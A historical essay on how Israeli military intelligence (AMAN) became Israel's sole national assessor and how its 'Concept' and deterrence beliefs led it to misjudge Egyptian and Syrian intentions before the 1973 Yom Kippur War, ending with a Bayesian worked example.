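# Israeli military intelligence's assessment monopoly before the 1973 Yom Kippur War

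## Why did Israel's defence in 1973 depend on an intelligence estimate?

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israeli intelligence had watched both armies build up along the front lines. Yet until that morning AMAN, the intelligence branch of the Israeli army's General Staff, advised the government that war was unlikely, and no other Israeli body had the task of producing a rival judgement. According to Shlaim (1976) in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Israel had ample and accurate information on its enemies' moves but misread the intention behind them.

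The war lasted about three weeks. Egyptian and Syrian aircraft and artillery opened fire at 14:05, and twenty-five minutes later the first Egyptian infantry were on the Israeli side of the Suez Canal. Syrian forces attacked in the north, on the Golan Heights. According to the Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire*, Israeli forces then retook the Golan and advanced into Syria, and in the south they crossed the canal and encircled the Egyptian Third Army before a ceasefire took hold in late October. The institute puts Israel's losses at more than 800 tanks, and the Israel State Archives (2023) count about 2,656 soldiers killed, over 7,200 soldiers and civilians injured and hundreds taken prisoner.

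### The front lines after 1967

In 1967 Israel beat Egypt, Syria and Jordan in six days, losing 983 people. It took the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria, along with the West Bank and the Gaza Strip, and the area under its control grew fourfold. The Israeli army now faced Egypt across the Suez Canal, a long way from any Israeli town.

Egypt did not accept the new line. Clashes along the canal grew into the War of Attrition of 1969–70, which killed more than 400 Israelis before the United States brokered a ceasefire in August 1970. A month later President Nasser of Egypt died and Anwar Sadat succeeded him. Sadat wanted the Sinai back and thought that only American pressure would make Israel return it. But according to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Gawrych, 1996), a study for the US Army's staff college, the US government was busy with Vietnam, China and détente with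 the Soviet Union, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, believed that a long stalemate would push the Arab governments towards moderation. In Israel, peace with the Arab states never became an urgent public question.

According to Gawrych, Sadat concluded in the second half of 1972 that only a large military operation across the canal would break the deadlock. He planned to seize a strip of land on the far bank, ten to fifteen kilometres deep and within the cover of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, inflict heavy losses and then negotiate from a stronger position. He did not expect to destroy the Israeli army. By April 1973 he had Syria as a partner. It was difficult to judge from Tel Aviv whether Egypt would attack, because Egypt was too weak to defeat Israel outright but had a good reason to start a war anyway.

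### An army of reservists

Israel had just over three million inhabitants in 1973 and could not keep a standing army as large as those of its neighbours, so it relied on reservists. Its founders had designed this system in the early 1950s, when the country was poor, was taking in more immigrants than it could afford and needed its workforce in civilian jobs (Oren, 2022, *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*). The army therefore sent most of its soldiers home after the armistices of 1949 and rebuilt itself around conscripts, who served two (later three) years and guarded the borders, and a small cadre of career soldiers who commanded them. The reservists were civilians who trained every year and whom the army could call up in an emergency.

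Most of the army's strength came from reservists. At the height of the war Israel had 260,000 soldiers mobilised, according to *Between Army, Society, and Law*, a study of the reservists' personal problems. That was roughly one in twelve inhabitants.

Gawrych describes two plans for defending the Sinai. Under Dovecote, regular forces alone, with some 18,000 troops, just over 300 tanks and seventy guns, would defeat a limited Egyptian crossing at the water's edge. Under Rock, the plan for a major war, the army would add two armoured divisions of reservists. The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment* gives only 450 soldiers in the line of forts along the canal, with 90 tanks nearby and 200 more a few hours away. Aerial photographs taken shortly before the attack showed about 100,000 Egyptian troops and 1,350 tanks on the other side. On the Golan, even after last-minute reinforcement,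 Israel had 177 tanks and 44 guns against virtually the whole Syrian army.

Writers differ on how much room Israel had for error. Gawrych holds that the land taken in 1967 gave the country strategic depth, meaning space in which to absorb an attack. In *Surprise Attack* (1996), the Israeli colonel Moni Chorev denies that it had any, and gives the closeness of vital targets to the borders as one of the main reasons Israel needed warning. The disagreement is smaller when the fronts are considered separately. The Sinai was a wide desert, and Israel could lose some of it without losing a town, but the Golan covered only 444 square miles. The Sinai also had a drawback, because reservists now had to cross it to reach the fighting.

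### What warning had to provide

Strategic warning is notice of an attack early enough for a government to mobilise its reserves or act diplomatically. A sentry who reports boats on the water may save his post, but his warning leaves no time to assemble a division.

Chorev divides a country's readiness into two layers. One is the permanent minimum, such as the garrisons on the canal. The other consists of emergency measures, above all the call-up of reserves, which a government takes only when it believes that an attack is coming. The Israeli army could not hold its units at full readiness for long, and its permanent minimum was far below what a massive attack would require, so Israel depended on warning to call up the reserves in time. Before reserve tanks could reach the front, intelligence officers had to recognise the danger, ministers had to decide on mobilisation, and the army had to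 carry it out. A delay at any step lengthened the time the regulars had to fight alone.

Gawrych writes that all Israeli war plans assumed nearly forty-eight hours' notice. In that time the reservists would mobilise and move to their assigned fronts, and the air force would attack the Arab anti-aircraft missiles so that it could then serve as flying artillery for the ground troops. This air support was especially important because after 1967 the army had spent heavily on tanks and aircraft and neglected its infantry and artillery. A late warning would leave the regulars short of both reserves and air support.

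The forty-eight hours rested on an assurance to the General Staff from Major General Eli Zeira, the director of AMAN, that he could give notice in time for an orderly call-up. After the war, the Agranat Commission, the state commission of inquiry into the failure, found no grounds for such an absolute guarantee. Chorev adds that nobody outside the intelligence services had the knowledge to check it. Chorev also cites General Ehud Barak's opinion that, even inside the services, any figure for the length of warning is largely speculation, since much of it depends on what the enemy does.

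Egypt's timetable supports Barak's argument. Sadat and President Asad of Syria fixed the date on 22 September and told only their war ministers and chiefs of staff. Egyptian division commanders learned it on 3 October, brigade commanders on 4 October, battalion and company commanders on 5 October, and platoon commanders six hours before the attack. An informant below the rank of brigade commander could not have given AMAN the date two days ahead. AMAN would have needed either a source near the very top or a willingness to infer an attack from troop movements.

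In the event, Israel had about ten hours' warning. At 03:50 on 6 October, a telephone call woke the prime minister with a message from an Egyptian source that the attack would come that day (Israel State Archives, 2023). The army began to call up its reserves only after this message, and reservists were still on their way to the mobilisation centres when the first shells fell.

### Why Israel could not mobilise at every alarm

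Calling up the reserves took workers out of their jobs all over the country, and the state had to pay for it, so even a cautious government had reason not to do it every time the Egyptian army moved. In Oren's view, the whole design of Israel's defence depended on intelligence that was accurate as well as early, because repeated false alarms would be unbearable and complacency could be disastrous.

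Israel had one such alarm in May 1973. Arab military activity increased and AMAN rated the probability of war as very low, but the government mobilised some reservists at the request of the chief of the General Staff. No attack came. Gawrych reports that the mobilisation was very costly to the treasury and, probably worse, that senior commanders questioned AMAN's assessments less closely when the signs returned in the autumn, because AMAN had been right in May. By then there were further reasons to hesitate, since a call-up would have fallen on the eve of Yom Kippur and a few weeks before a general election.

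So somebody had to sort the real alarms from the false ones.

### From raw intelligence to an estimate

Raw intelligence is material that analysts have not yet interpreted, such as an agent's report, an intercepted message or a photograph of a tank park. An estimate is the analysts' judgement, based on that material, of what an adversary can do and intends to do. The national estimate is the one a government bases its decisions on.

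Analysts can count tanks, but Chorev points out that intentions are harder to assess, particularly where a single leader decides, because he can change his mind at the last minute. An estimate therefore has to include assumptions, which Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) describes as unavoidable and as filling the gaps between pieces of concrete intelligence. AMAN's central assumption in 1973, which Israelis came to call the Concept, was that Egypt would not start a war before it could strike Israel's air force or rear, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

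A meeting ten months before the war shows how the process worked, and most of the people who mattered in October 1973 were already in their posts. In November 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, passed on raw reports from its sources that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Golda Meir, prime minister since 1969, called a consultation for 1 December. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarises the minutes. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister and a former chief of the General Staff, expected shooting incidents on the canal early in the new year, but not full-scale war. Zeira then gave AMAN's estimate that the chance of the Egyptians trying to cross the canal was "close to zero" and the chance of a new war of attrition was very small.

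Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of the General Staff, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway because he thought Sadat was capable of acting illogically. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, was more doubtful. He thought Israel should assume that fighting was possible in any scenario, although he too expected local incidents rather than a general assault. When the full cabinet discussed the matter two days later, Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

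December passed quietly, but that did not settle who had judged Sadat better. Israel later received news that he had dropped his plan for the moment, so he may have been serious about it. Estimates of this kind are hard to check even in hindsight, and the ministers had to rely on them again in May and in the autumn, during the second and third alarms in ten months. AMAN's research department, under Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, produced the analysis behind Zeira's statements, and Zeira and Shalev presented the October 1973 judgement that war had only a "low probability".

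In 1973, Israeli military intelligence held an assessment monopoly, meaning that only it had the mandate, staff and access to evidence needed to produce the national estimate. What difference did the monopoly make? And what, if anything, does the answer suggest about the companies that build the most advanced AI models, which are now the main assessors of their own products' risks?

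## How did AMAN come to be the only national assessor?

AMAN gained its monopoly gradually, over about twenty years, rather than through a single decision. During that time, the other intelligence bodies lost influence or never acquired analysts. Only one committee proposed a counterweight to AMAN, and it was not created.

### From a colonel's department to the "national estimator"

In 1948 army intelligence was a department under the chief of operations. According to Oren, Israel took this arrangement from the British army, where the intelligence chief ranked below the officers in charge of personnel and supplies. David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister and also defence minister, adopted it with Yigael Yadin, who ran operations in the 1948 war. Yadin's intelligence chiefs were colonels. The department became a full branch of the General Staff in December 1953, according to *ראשית קהילת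 המודיעין בישראל* (Siman Tov, 2013), a Hebrew study of the early intelligence services that draws on army archives. Its director became a general under Dayan, then chief of staff.

The Foreign Ministry had also run secret operations abroad in the early years. At the end of 1950, a committee advised Ben-Gurion to separate diplomacy from espionage, and he moved these operations to a new authority under his own office. That authority became the operational arm of the Mossad. The ministry kept a research department but, according to Siman Tov, no longer had a major role, and the remaining competition was between the army and the Mossad.

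In its first year, AMAN's research unit was supposed to study only military questions, and the Foreign Ministry was to supply the political analysis. AMAN soon took up political research too, arguing that security was too broad a subject to exclude foreign policy. The Knesset's parliamentary inquiry, *The Committee of Enquiry into the Intelligence System* (2004), gives the more practical explanation that the young state relied on the army for all sorts of national tasks because the army had organisation, money and people. It adds that political research is not military intelligence's job in most western countries.

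Ben-Gurion was content with the result. When his foreign minister, Moshe Sharett, complained in cabinet that the ministry's research department had too small a budget, Ben-Gurion answered that the department itself was a waste, since AMAN already did the work well. In 1956 he asked his adviser Shaul Avigur to look for duplication among the services. Avigur reported in January 1957 and favoured merging the two research units. Sharett, who had left office by then, objected in his diary that AMAN collected facts to prove its own political thesis, while the ministry's researchers recorded them without a preconceived position. He was hardly neutral, but AMAN faced a similar complaint after 1973. The merger never happened, and neither did Avigur's larger plan for a central body to manage all the services.

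Avigur also warned that the existing arrangement might become intolerable once different people served as prime minister and defence minister. He thought it was perhaps tolerable while one man held both posts, because he could coordinate the services himself. In 1973 Meir was prime minister and Dayan was defence minister.

By January 1962 AMAN's director, Chaim Herzog, was describing his branch to the chief of staff as the "national estimator", though it was not yet as dominant as that title suggests. Oren (2022) argues in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* that foreign ministers played the main part in strategic assessment for two decades after 1948, and that Ben-Gurion hardly ever invited an officer below the chief of staff to a cabinet meeting. Isser Harel, who headed the Mossad and controlled the internal security service, the Shin Bet, twice challenged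 AMAN's more optimistic estimates, in 1956 over a Soviet threat to strike Israel and in the early 1960s over German scientists who were building rockets for Egypt.

The Agranat Commission (1974), by contrast, found that for many years before the war only AMAN had evaluated intelligence. The two accounts are probably compatible, because AMAN had the only large staff of analysts, while the competing judgements came from powerful individuals who could make a prime minister listen. This check depended on who held office, and Harel left his post soon afterwards.

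### The committee of 1963

Harel considered the German rocket scientists a critical threat, but AMAN, under Meir Amit, did not. Ben-Gurion was rebuilding relations with West Germany and sided with AMAN. Harel then accused AMAN of fitting its estimate to the prime minister's wishes and resigned. Ben-Gurion put Amit in temporary charge of the Mossad in Harel's place, while Amit still directed AMAN.

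On 14 June 1963, two days before he resigned, Ben-Gurion asked Yadin and Zeev Sherf, the cabinet secretary, to examine the whole system. According to Siman Tov, they were to consider whether the services duplicated each other's work, whether the Mossad did things unrelated to security, whether the services should merge, whether the Shin Bet should remain under the Defence Ministry, and whether the Foreign Ministry should keep its research department. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, adds that Ben-Gurion wanted to ensure that a later prime minister, who might not also be defence minister, would still receive the full picture.

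Yadin and Sherf reported to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, on 31 July. Two of their proposals concerned the estimate itself:

- Eshkol should strengthen the Foreign Ministry's research department as a counterweight to AMAN. A prime minister, they wrote, should preferably receive political assessments from more than one source.
- He should appoint an intelligence adviser, who would attend the meetings of the service heads, could demand information from any service, and would examine the estimates submitted to the prime minister.

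They turned down a plan by Amit that went in the opposite direction. He had proposed joining AMAN and the Mossad in one central intelligence service, whose head would answer to the chief of staff on military matters and to the prime minister on everything else. Tzvi Tzur, the chief of staff, asked whether it was right for an officer under his command to go to the defence minister and argue against him. Amit withdrew the plan.

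Writers disagree about what became of the report. Roll says that Eshkol left it largely unimplemented, while Siman Tov goes through the recommendations and concludes that the government adopted most of them. Oren wrote in one 2022 article that Eshkol carried out some of the proposals and in another that nobody ever acted on them. Looking at which proposals succeeded resolves most of this disagreement. Eshkol removed the Shin Bet from the Defence Ministry, AMAN handed its unit for operations abroad to the Mossad, and the service heads began to meet regularly again. These changes settled who ran which operations but did not give the prime minister a second opinion on AMAN's estimate.

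The adviser's post did exist for a while, first under Sherf. About two years after the report, Eshkol gave it to Harel, and Amit threatened three times to resign over him. Harel looked into a few subjects, such as relations with Asian countries, until Eshkol stopped inviting him to discussions, and he left complaining that he had no real powers. Time's *Israel* described his tenure as ten months of inactivity. Harel's personality made things worse, but in Oren's view the post itself was likely to cause friction, since the adviser had no organisation of his own and had to compete with the heads of established services. Eshkol abolished the post after Harel left.

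Siman Tov records no step to strengthen the Foreign Ministry's research department, and the Agranat Commission had to repeat the recommendation eleven years later.

I suspect that good relations also played a part.

The quarrel that had prompted the review was over. Amit's successor at AMAN, Aharon Yariv, was his friend, and the two services now shared material freely. In January 1964 Zeira, then AMAN's head of collection, wrote to Amit that a "revolution" was under way, citing as proof the first intercom line between the two directors. Now that the services were cooperating, a prime minister had little reason to pay for a second set of analysts. He also heard less dissent after Harel left.

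### Who could do what in 1973

By 1973 the work was divided roughly as follows.

| Body | Answered to | Collection | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAN | Chief of the General Staff | Yes, including intercepted communications | The national estimate, military and political |
| Mossad | Prime minister | Yes, through agents abroad | No research department of its own |
| Foreign Ministry | Foreign minister | Reports from embassies | A weak research unit |
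| Navy, air force and regional commands | Their own commanders | Within their own field | Within their own field |
| Prime minister's office | Prime minister | None | No intelligence adviser or staff |

When an agent in Egypt sent the Mossad a report, the Mossad had nobody to study it in depth, so it passed the report to AMAN. AMAN's research department interpreted the report by comparing it with intercepts, photographs and earlier reports. The chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister then received the report with that interpretation attached. Analysts have to interpret such reports, because an isolated sentence from an agent may be a rumour or a plant. But AMAN's was the only professional interpretation the report would get, and a minister who doubted it had no other analysts to ask.

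Zamir, the head of the Mossad in 1973, goes further. He writes in *Intelligence in the Prime Minister's Bureau* (Zamir, 2016) that no critical report reached the leadership in raw form, and that AMAN's commentary often deprived the reports of their meaning. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the claim is probably too sweeping, since raw Mossad reports led to Meir's consultation of December 1972. It is harder to dispute his point that Meir had no staff who could draw independent conclusions from the material she received, and so depended almost completely on the defence minister and the General Staff.

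AMAN could also decide when to pass on a report. Shalev told the Agranat Commission that on the day before the war his deputy read one report word for word to Zeira, who ordered a delay. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, the report reached Elazar only at 6:35 the next morning. Zeira said he did not remember whether he had held it back, but he also wrote that AMAN had not thought it added anything to the existing assessment. If that was the reason, AMAN was using its estimate to decide which evidence was worth sending, and the people who might have questioned the estimate did not see that evidence in time.

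AMAN was not the only filter, however. According to Israel National News, Zamir testified that Meir did not receive some important information in the days before the war because "we didn't want to give the Prime Minister an incomplete report".

### The British and American systems

Britain had set up a Joint Intelligence Committee in 1936, in which the armed services, the Foreign Office and the secret services worked out a common assessment for ministers. Israel copied the British army's staff system but not the committee that Britain placed above it. Roll notes that Israel still has no equivalent.

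The United States had started with the opposite problem of scattered intelligence. According to an early review that the CIA has since released, the State Department, the Army and the Navy each had their own intelligence, and after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 American leaders concluded that somebody had to combine it. They created the CIA for this purpose, but the State Department and the armed forces kept their own analysts, so in 1973 an American president could still hear more than one assessment. Oren points out that the Israelis blamed centralisation for the surprise of 1973, whereas the Americans had centralised intelligence in response to Pearl Harbor.

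The comparison with Britain and the United States shows that Israel had other models to choose from, but it doesn't prove that either would have done better in Israel's place. Ben-Gurion told his cabinet in July 1958 that both countries' intelligence was "worthless", because neither had known of that month's coup in Baghdad until the last moment.

### The case for a single assessor

There were decent reasons for leaving the estimate with AMAN. The most obvious was that Israel, a small country, had few trained analysts, and a second research department would have drawn on the same people. Roll reports that two former AMAN officers, Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, still argue that moving the main responsibility to a civilian body would be expensive. These are good arguments against building a second AMAN, but they are weaker against Yadin and Sherf's proposal for one adviser and a better Foreign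 Ministry unit.

Another argument was that AMAN handled both collection and research. Amit described intelligence as a closed circle, in which collectors supply researchers with material and researchers tell collectors what to look for next, and he thought that researchers cut off from the collectors could not do their job. AMAN could also act faster, since a single body does not have to negotiate a common text with its rivals before issuing a warning. Speed mattered because Israel's war plans assumed about forty-eight hours' notice.

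Responsibility was also clearer with a single national assessor. The Knesset committee complained in 2004 that the boundaries between the services were so badly defined that one could blame almost any failure on all of them. In 1974, by contrast, the Agranat Commission could name the two officers primarily responsible for the estimate. But it also found that nobody had clearly divided authority over security between the government, the defence minister and the chief of staff, so it was much less clear who had to act on the danger.

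Finally, the threat was military. Enemy armies stood on the borders, and army officers are the natural people to judge what tanks and bridging equipment can do. This argument fits 1973 least well, because AMAN could count the Egyptian army, but the open question was what Sadat intended. Answering it required understanding Egyptian politics at least as well as Egyptian tanks. Yadin and Sherf had wanted a stronger Foreign Ministry unit for such political questions.

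### In what sense was it a monopoly?

"Monopoly" can refer to the mandate to produce the estimate, the staff who could produce one, or the evidence behind it. AMAN controlled each to a different degree.

AMAN's monopoly on the mandate for national assessment was close to complete. The Agranat Commission found that AMAN's evaluation was the only one that the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet received. The monopoly seems to have rested more on custom than on law. Herzog had used the title of national estimator in a letter about his own branch, and when a later director claimed overall responsibility for the national assessment, the Knesset committee called it "a crown it is not entitled to". Custom was still enough to sustain the monopoly, and Zamir says that the Mossad had no place in the defence minister's regular forum, where the main discussions of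 security and intelligence took place.

AMAN also had nearly all the analysts. The commission called its research department the only body in the country engaged in intelligence research. This was a slight exaggeration, because the Foreign Ministry had its own unit, and the navy, the air force and the regional commands had intelligence divisions. On the eve of the war, the director of naval intelligence issued his own war warning to the fleet with the navy commander's approval. But these divisions were junior, covered only their own fields and did not see all the national sources, so they could not have written a rival estimate of whether Egypt and Syria would go to war.

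AMAN never had a monopoly on evidence. The Mossad ran its own agents, and Zamir could go directly to Meir. Ministers could question Zeira in person, and Dayan, a former chief of staff, could read a military map. Meir also had evidence that AMAN lacked. According to Oren, Zeira complained after the war that she had told only three or four confidants, not including him, about her secret diplomatic contacts with Kissinger and Sadat. His analysts were therefore judging Sadat's intentions without knowing what Sadat was saying in private, and Meir had no analysts of her own to assess it.

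## What did AMAN believe, and why did contrary evidence not change its mind?

AMAN's analysts could not read Sadat's mind, so they judged his intentions largely by the weapons he lacked. Set out as an argument, the Concept looks like this:

1. Egypt will not start a war until it can strike deep inside Israel, above all at the main airfields.
2. Egypt does not yet have the aircraft or missiles for such strikes.
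3. Syria will not start a full-scale war unless Egypt attacks at the same time.
4. So neither country will attack for the time being.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so it could be wrong only if at least one of them was false. The premise about Syria held up, since Syria attacked on the same afternoon as Egypt. An intelligence service could check the premise about Egypt's weapons by watching for deliveries of aircraft and missiles. But the premise that Egypt would wait for those weapons depended on a decision by its leaders, which Sadat could change without moving any forces.

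### Where the Concept came from

According to Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, Ashraf Marwan, Nasser's son-in-law and an Israeli agent, learned from Egyptian discussions and documents that Egypt would wait for a weapon that could hit Israeli cities before going to war. Analysts at AMAN and in the air force then endorsed this idea. Israeli aircraft could bomb Cairo at will, and Sadat wanted to be able to retaliate. Once each side could hurt the other's population, he could expect Israel to keep the fighting inside the Sinai.

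In the Agranat Commission's version of the requirement, Egypt was waiting until it could paralyse the Israeli air force on the ground. If Oren's version is right, Egypt needed far less before it could risk a war, because a few missiles can threaten a city but can't close an air force's bases.

Each version was reasonable when AMAN adopted it. In 1967, as Gawrych recounts, Israel destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and its tanks then crossed the Sinai with relative ease. In January 1970 Israeli aircraft bombed the Egyptian heartland, and Nasser flew secretly to Moscow to ask for Soviet crews to defend his cities. By 1972 Egypt had about 550 combat aircraft against Israel's 432, but the Soviet Union refused to supply the more advanced MiG-23s and Tu-22s that Egypt wanted. Egyptian pilots flew about 70 hours a year, compared with 200 for Israeli pilots. Senior Israeli officers thought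 Egypt was still a couple of years from being able to strike deep inside Israel.

The Concept accurately described the Egyptian high command's thinking in early 1972. At a meeting with Sadat that January, the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued against fighting soon. The army's internal studies predicted 17,000 casualties in crossing the canal, and Soviet calculations put losses in the first four days as high as 35,000. Sadiq couldn't see what Egypt would gain from such a battle, even if it held on to a bit of the Sinai. He wanted to wait until he had 250,000 well-trained troops who could win a decisive battle, and he stressed that the Egyptian air force could not yet challenge Israel's. Most of the senior commanders agreed with him.

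### Sadat stops waiting

Sadat was unwilling to wait the five to ten years his generals wanted. The Egyptian public was impatient with a situation that was neither war nor peace, and the economy could not stay on a war footing much longer.

Sadat called his commanders to his house at Giza on 24 October 1972, according to the memoirs of Mahmoud Fahmy (1996), who commanded the Egyptian navy. Sadat told the generals, as he had before, that he needed only ten centimetres of the canal's east bank and would finish the job by political means. Abdel Qader Hassan, the deputy war minister, asked whether he meant a limited war or the liberation of the occupied land. Hassan objected that the army lacked the ammunition to reach the mountain passes in the Sinai. He also pointed out that Israel could bomb Egypt's dams, bridges and factories, while Egypt had no weapon that could strike deep inside Israel.

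This was the Concept's central premise, and one of Sadat's own generals was putting it to him. Sadat insulted Hassan, ended the meeting, and within days dismissed Hassan, Sadiq, Fahmy and the commander of the Cairo district. Fahmy is not a neutral witness, since he says he lost his post merely for trying to calm the quarrel, but Gawrych also reports the stormy session and the dismissals. According to Fahmy, Sadat answered that the generals were mistaken if they thought the limited operation would include no deep strikes. But he no longer intended to put off the war until he had the aircraft.

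The Mossad's reports of November 1972, which Zeira discounted, make more sense given that Sadat had just removed the men who insisted on waiting. Kipnis (2023) describes how Sadat also opened a secret channel to Kissinger in February 1973 while preparing his army for a limited war in case his peace initiative failed. So signs that Sadat wanted to negotiate were weak evidence that he was not preparing to fight.

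### A war without the missing aircraft

Sadat could do without a strong air force because his objective was so small. An army crossing 200 kilometres of open desert needs control of the air to keep enemy aircraft from destroying its columns, but the strip he meant to seize lay within range of the dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles that Egypt had built up on its side of the canal since the War of Attrition. The missiles could not win control of the air over the Sinai, but they could inflict heavy losses on Israeli aircraft attacking the canal bridges and the troops around them.

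*Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* records an earlier warning by Ezer Weizman, a former air force commander, that Egypt could start a war whenever it liked if Israel left the missile sites intact. But according to Hacohen, a retired Israeli general, in *The Yom Kippur War*, the air force's commander, Motti Hod, told Elazar in April 1973 that his aircraft could hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. Hacohen argues that the missile belt should have forced the army to rethink what it expected of the air force, but did not. The missile belt should also have made AMAN ask whether Egypt still needed the aircraft it was waiting for.

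Egypt also received Scuds, Soviet surface-to-surface missiles that could reach Israeli cities, but writers disagree about when. Gawrych dates a small delivery to mid-September 1973, while Oren says the missiles had been in the country since early summer. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a book chapter on Soviet support for the attack, adds that they came with Soviet operators. Oren describes a long argument inside Israeli intelligence over whether the missiles had arrived and who controlled them. The analysts finally decided that the Egyptian army probably could not use them yet.

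They may have been right about that. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* reproduces the Mossad's report of a meeting with its Egyptian source on 5 October. The source said that the new medium-range missiles were not operational and would play no part in the attack, but that if Israel bombed deep inside Egypt, Egyptian bombers would fire air-to-surface missiles at Tel Aviv. *the mossad did its part*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, likewise says documents showed that Egypt already had bombers and Scuds to deter Israel from such raids. So it's unclear whether Egypt had met the condition in Oren's version of the Concept. It certainly had not met the condition in the commission's version, since it had no prospect of paralysing Israel's airfields, so on that version Egypt went to war while the premise about its weapons was still true.

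This suggests that AMAN put its effort into the wrong question, since it could track Soviet deliveries accurately and still miss that Sadat had stopped waiting for them. The commission concluded that the Concept had "in practice become obsolete". It noted that Zeira had been in his post for only a year and had inherited the Concept from his predecessors, though he then helped to strengthen it. Shalev testified that he had been ready to re-examine the Concept from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations had never departed from it.

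### The belief that the Arabs were deterred

AMAN also believed that Egypt and Syria were too afraid of the Israeli army to attack. Shai (2020), in *Golda Meir*, treats this as a separate conception. He says it began in 1971 and gained most of its strength in the spring of 1973, when an alert passed without a war. In his account, Soviet pressure had stopped Egypt and Syria that time, but nobody in Israel knew this.

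Both beliefs led AMAN to forecast that there would be no war, but one was easier to refute than the other. The Concept depended on a missing weapon, so that weapon's arrival would have undermined it. The deterrence belief was about what Arab leaders felt, and it's hard to say what AMAN would have accepted as evidence against it. When Meir asked in the discussions before the war why the Arabs were afraid, AMAN's officers replied that "the Arabs are always apprehensive", and added that Israel had shot down 13 Syrian aircraft in September. Shai points out that their answers contained no facts showing that fear was holding the Arabs back.

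In practice AMAN often relied on deterrence alone. Shalev told Meir's consultation on 3 October that a joint war seemed unlikely because, in the words of the commission's partial report, there had been "no change in their assessment of the state of forces in Sinai". AMAN gave much the same reason in its last estimate before the war. Neither statement depended on whether Egypt had Scuds, so an analyst who accepted that it did could still have concluded that war was unlikely.

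The deterrence belief also had political support. Shalom's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* examines a speech Dayan gave to senior security officials in July 1973. Dayan dwelt on the improving relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which wanted a war in the Middle East, and said little about the military balance. Zeira had told the cabinet in April that the Soviet Union kept warning the Arabs that a war would be a disaster. In May he told a Knesset committee that the thaw between the superpowers had removed the foundation of Egypt's foreign policy.

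Zeira was probably right about this, but it did not make war less likely. Because of the thaw, neither superpower was in a hurry to get the Sinai back for Sadat, which gave him a reason to fight. AMAN instead took the thaw as a sign that he would not. At a General Staff meeting in April, someone, most likely Zeira himself, had said that if the Egyptians decided to fight, they would do so even if the Russians told them not to. Shalom finds that the dominant view in Israel was still that Moscow could and would restrain Egypt.

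American intelligence made a similar mistake. Cohen and Davis (2012), in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, write that both countries' services thought an Arab attack would be illogical given Israel's military superiority, and that Washington assumed until the end that deterrence would hold. Since the Americans had several agencies, AMAN's monopoly can't have been the only cause of the belief.

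Hacohen argues that Sadat knew very well how strong Israel was, so he gave up on reconquering the Sinai and chose a small objective that he could reach. On this view, Israel deterred the war it expected but did little to deter the one Sadat planned. I find this more convincing than the historian Yoav Gelber's argument that Israel had lost its deterrent power without noticing. The Mossad's source said something close to Hacohen's view on 5 October. When his handlers asked about the logic of starting a war now, he answered that it made no sense, but he still put the chance of an attack the next day at 99 per cent.

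### One build-up, two harmless explanations

By the beginning of October AMAN could see most of the Egyptian and Syrian armies at the front. The commission called the deployment unprecedented in its size and in the way the forces faced the front lines. AMAN explained the Egyptian troops as part of a large exercise, like those Egypt had held before, and the Syrian troops as a defensive measure by a government that feared an Israeli attack after losing 13 aircraft. According to Shai, intelligence officers argued on 1 October that the Syrian alert came from "fears of our forces" and not from plans to attack.

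Both explanations had some basis, since Egypt did hold regular exercises and Syria did have grounds for alarm. But they worked equally well for almost any number of troops. AMAN could interpret more Syrian tanks as a sign of greater fear, and more Egyptian bridging equipment as a sign of a more realistic exercise, so evidence for an attack did not change its estimate.

For AMAN to be right, Egypt also had to be holding its largest exercise in the same week that Syria was having its worst scare. This could have been a coincidence, but a joint attack would explain both deployments, so AMAN should have been somewhat less confident that they were harmless.

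### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps show how an analyst could look at all this evidence and hardly change his mind. The numbers are illustrative because AMAN gave its estimates in words.

Suppose that, before any troops move, there is a 5% chance that Egypt is planning a war this autumn, and that if it is, there is a 90% chance of seeing a build-up like that of October 1973. Whether a build-up makes war very likely then depends on how often the same build-up would appear without a war.

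In 1,000 hypothetical autumns like this one, Egypt plans a war in 50, and a build-up appears in 45 of those 50. In the other 950 there is no war, but there may be an exercise. The table shows two possibilities.

| Chance that an exercise produces the same build-up | Build-ups with a war | Build-ups without a war | Chance of war after seeing a build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 | 760 | 45 out of 805, or about 5.6% |
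| 10% | 45 | 95 | 45 out of 140, or about 32% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. The analyst multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence if war is coming divided by its chance if it is not. In the upper row the ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so the odds barely change. In the lower row it is 90/10, or 9, and the odds become 9 to 19.

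An analyst in the upper row reasons correctly and gives the build-up the weight it deserves on his assumptions. More photographs of the same kind won't help him much, because he expects to see them during an exercise too. He can find out whether he is wrong only by testing the 80%.

AMAN could have done this by comparing the deployment with earlier exercises and asking whether any had put so many troops so close to the canal, facing the same way. The commission's finding that the deployment was unprecedented implies that none had, in which case 80% was much too high. Zeira could also have looked for evidence that would appear before a war but not during an exercise. The commission criticised him for not using additional measures available to him that might have produced important information, and attributed this failure to his attachment to the Concept.

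The example also shows how analysts could count the Concept twice, as though one assumption were two separate pieces of evidence. They started with a low estimate of the chance of war because the Concept held that Egypt lacked the weapons for one. The same assumption then made them readier to accept the exercise as an explanation, because if Egypt was not going to fight, its troops had to be there for some other reason.

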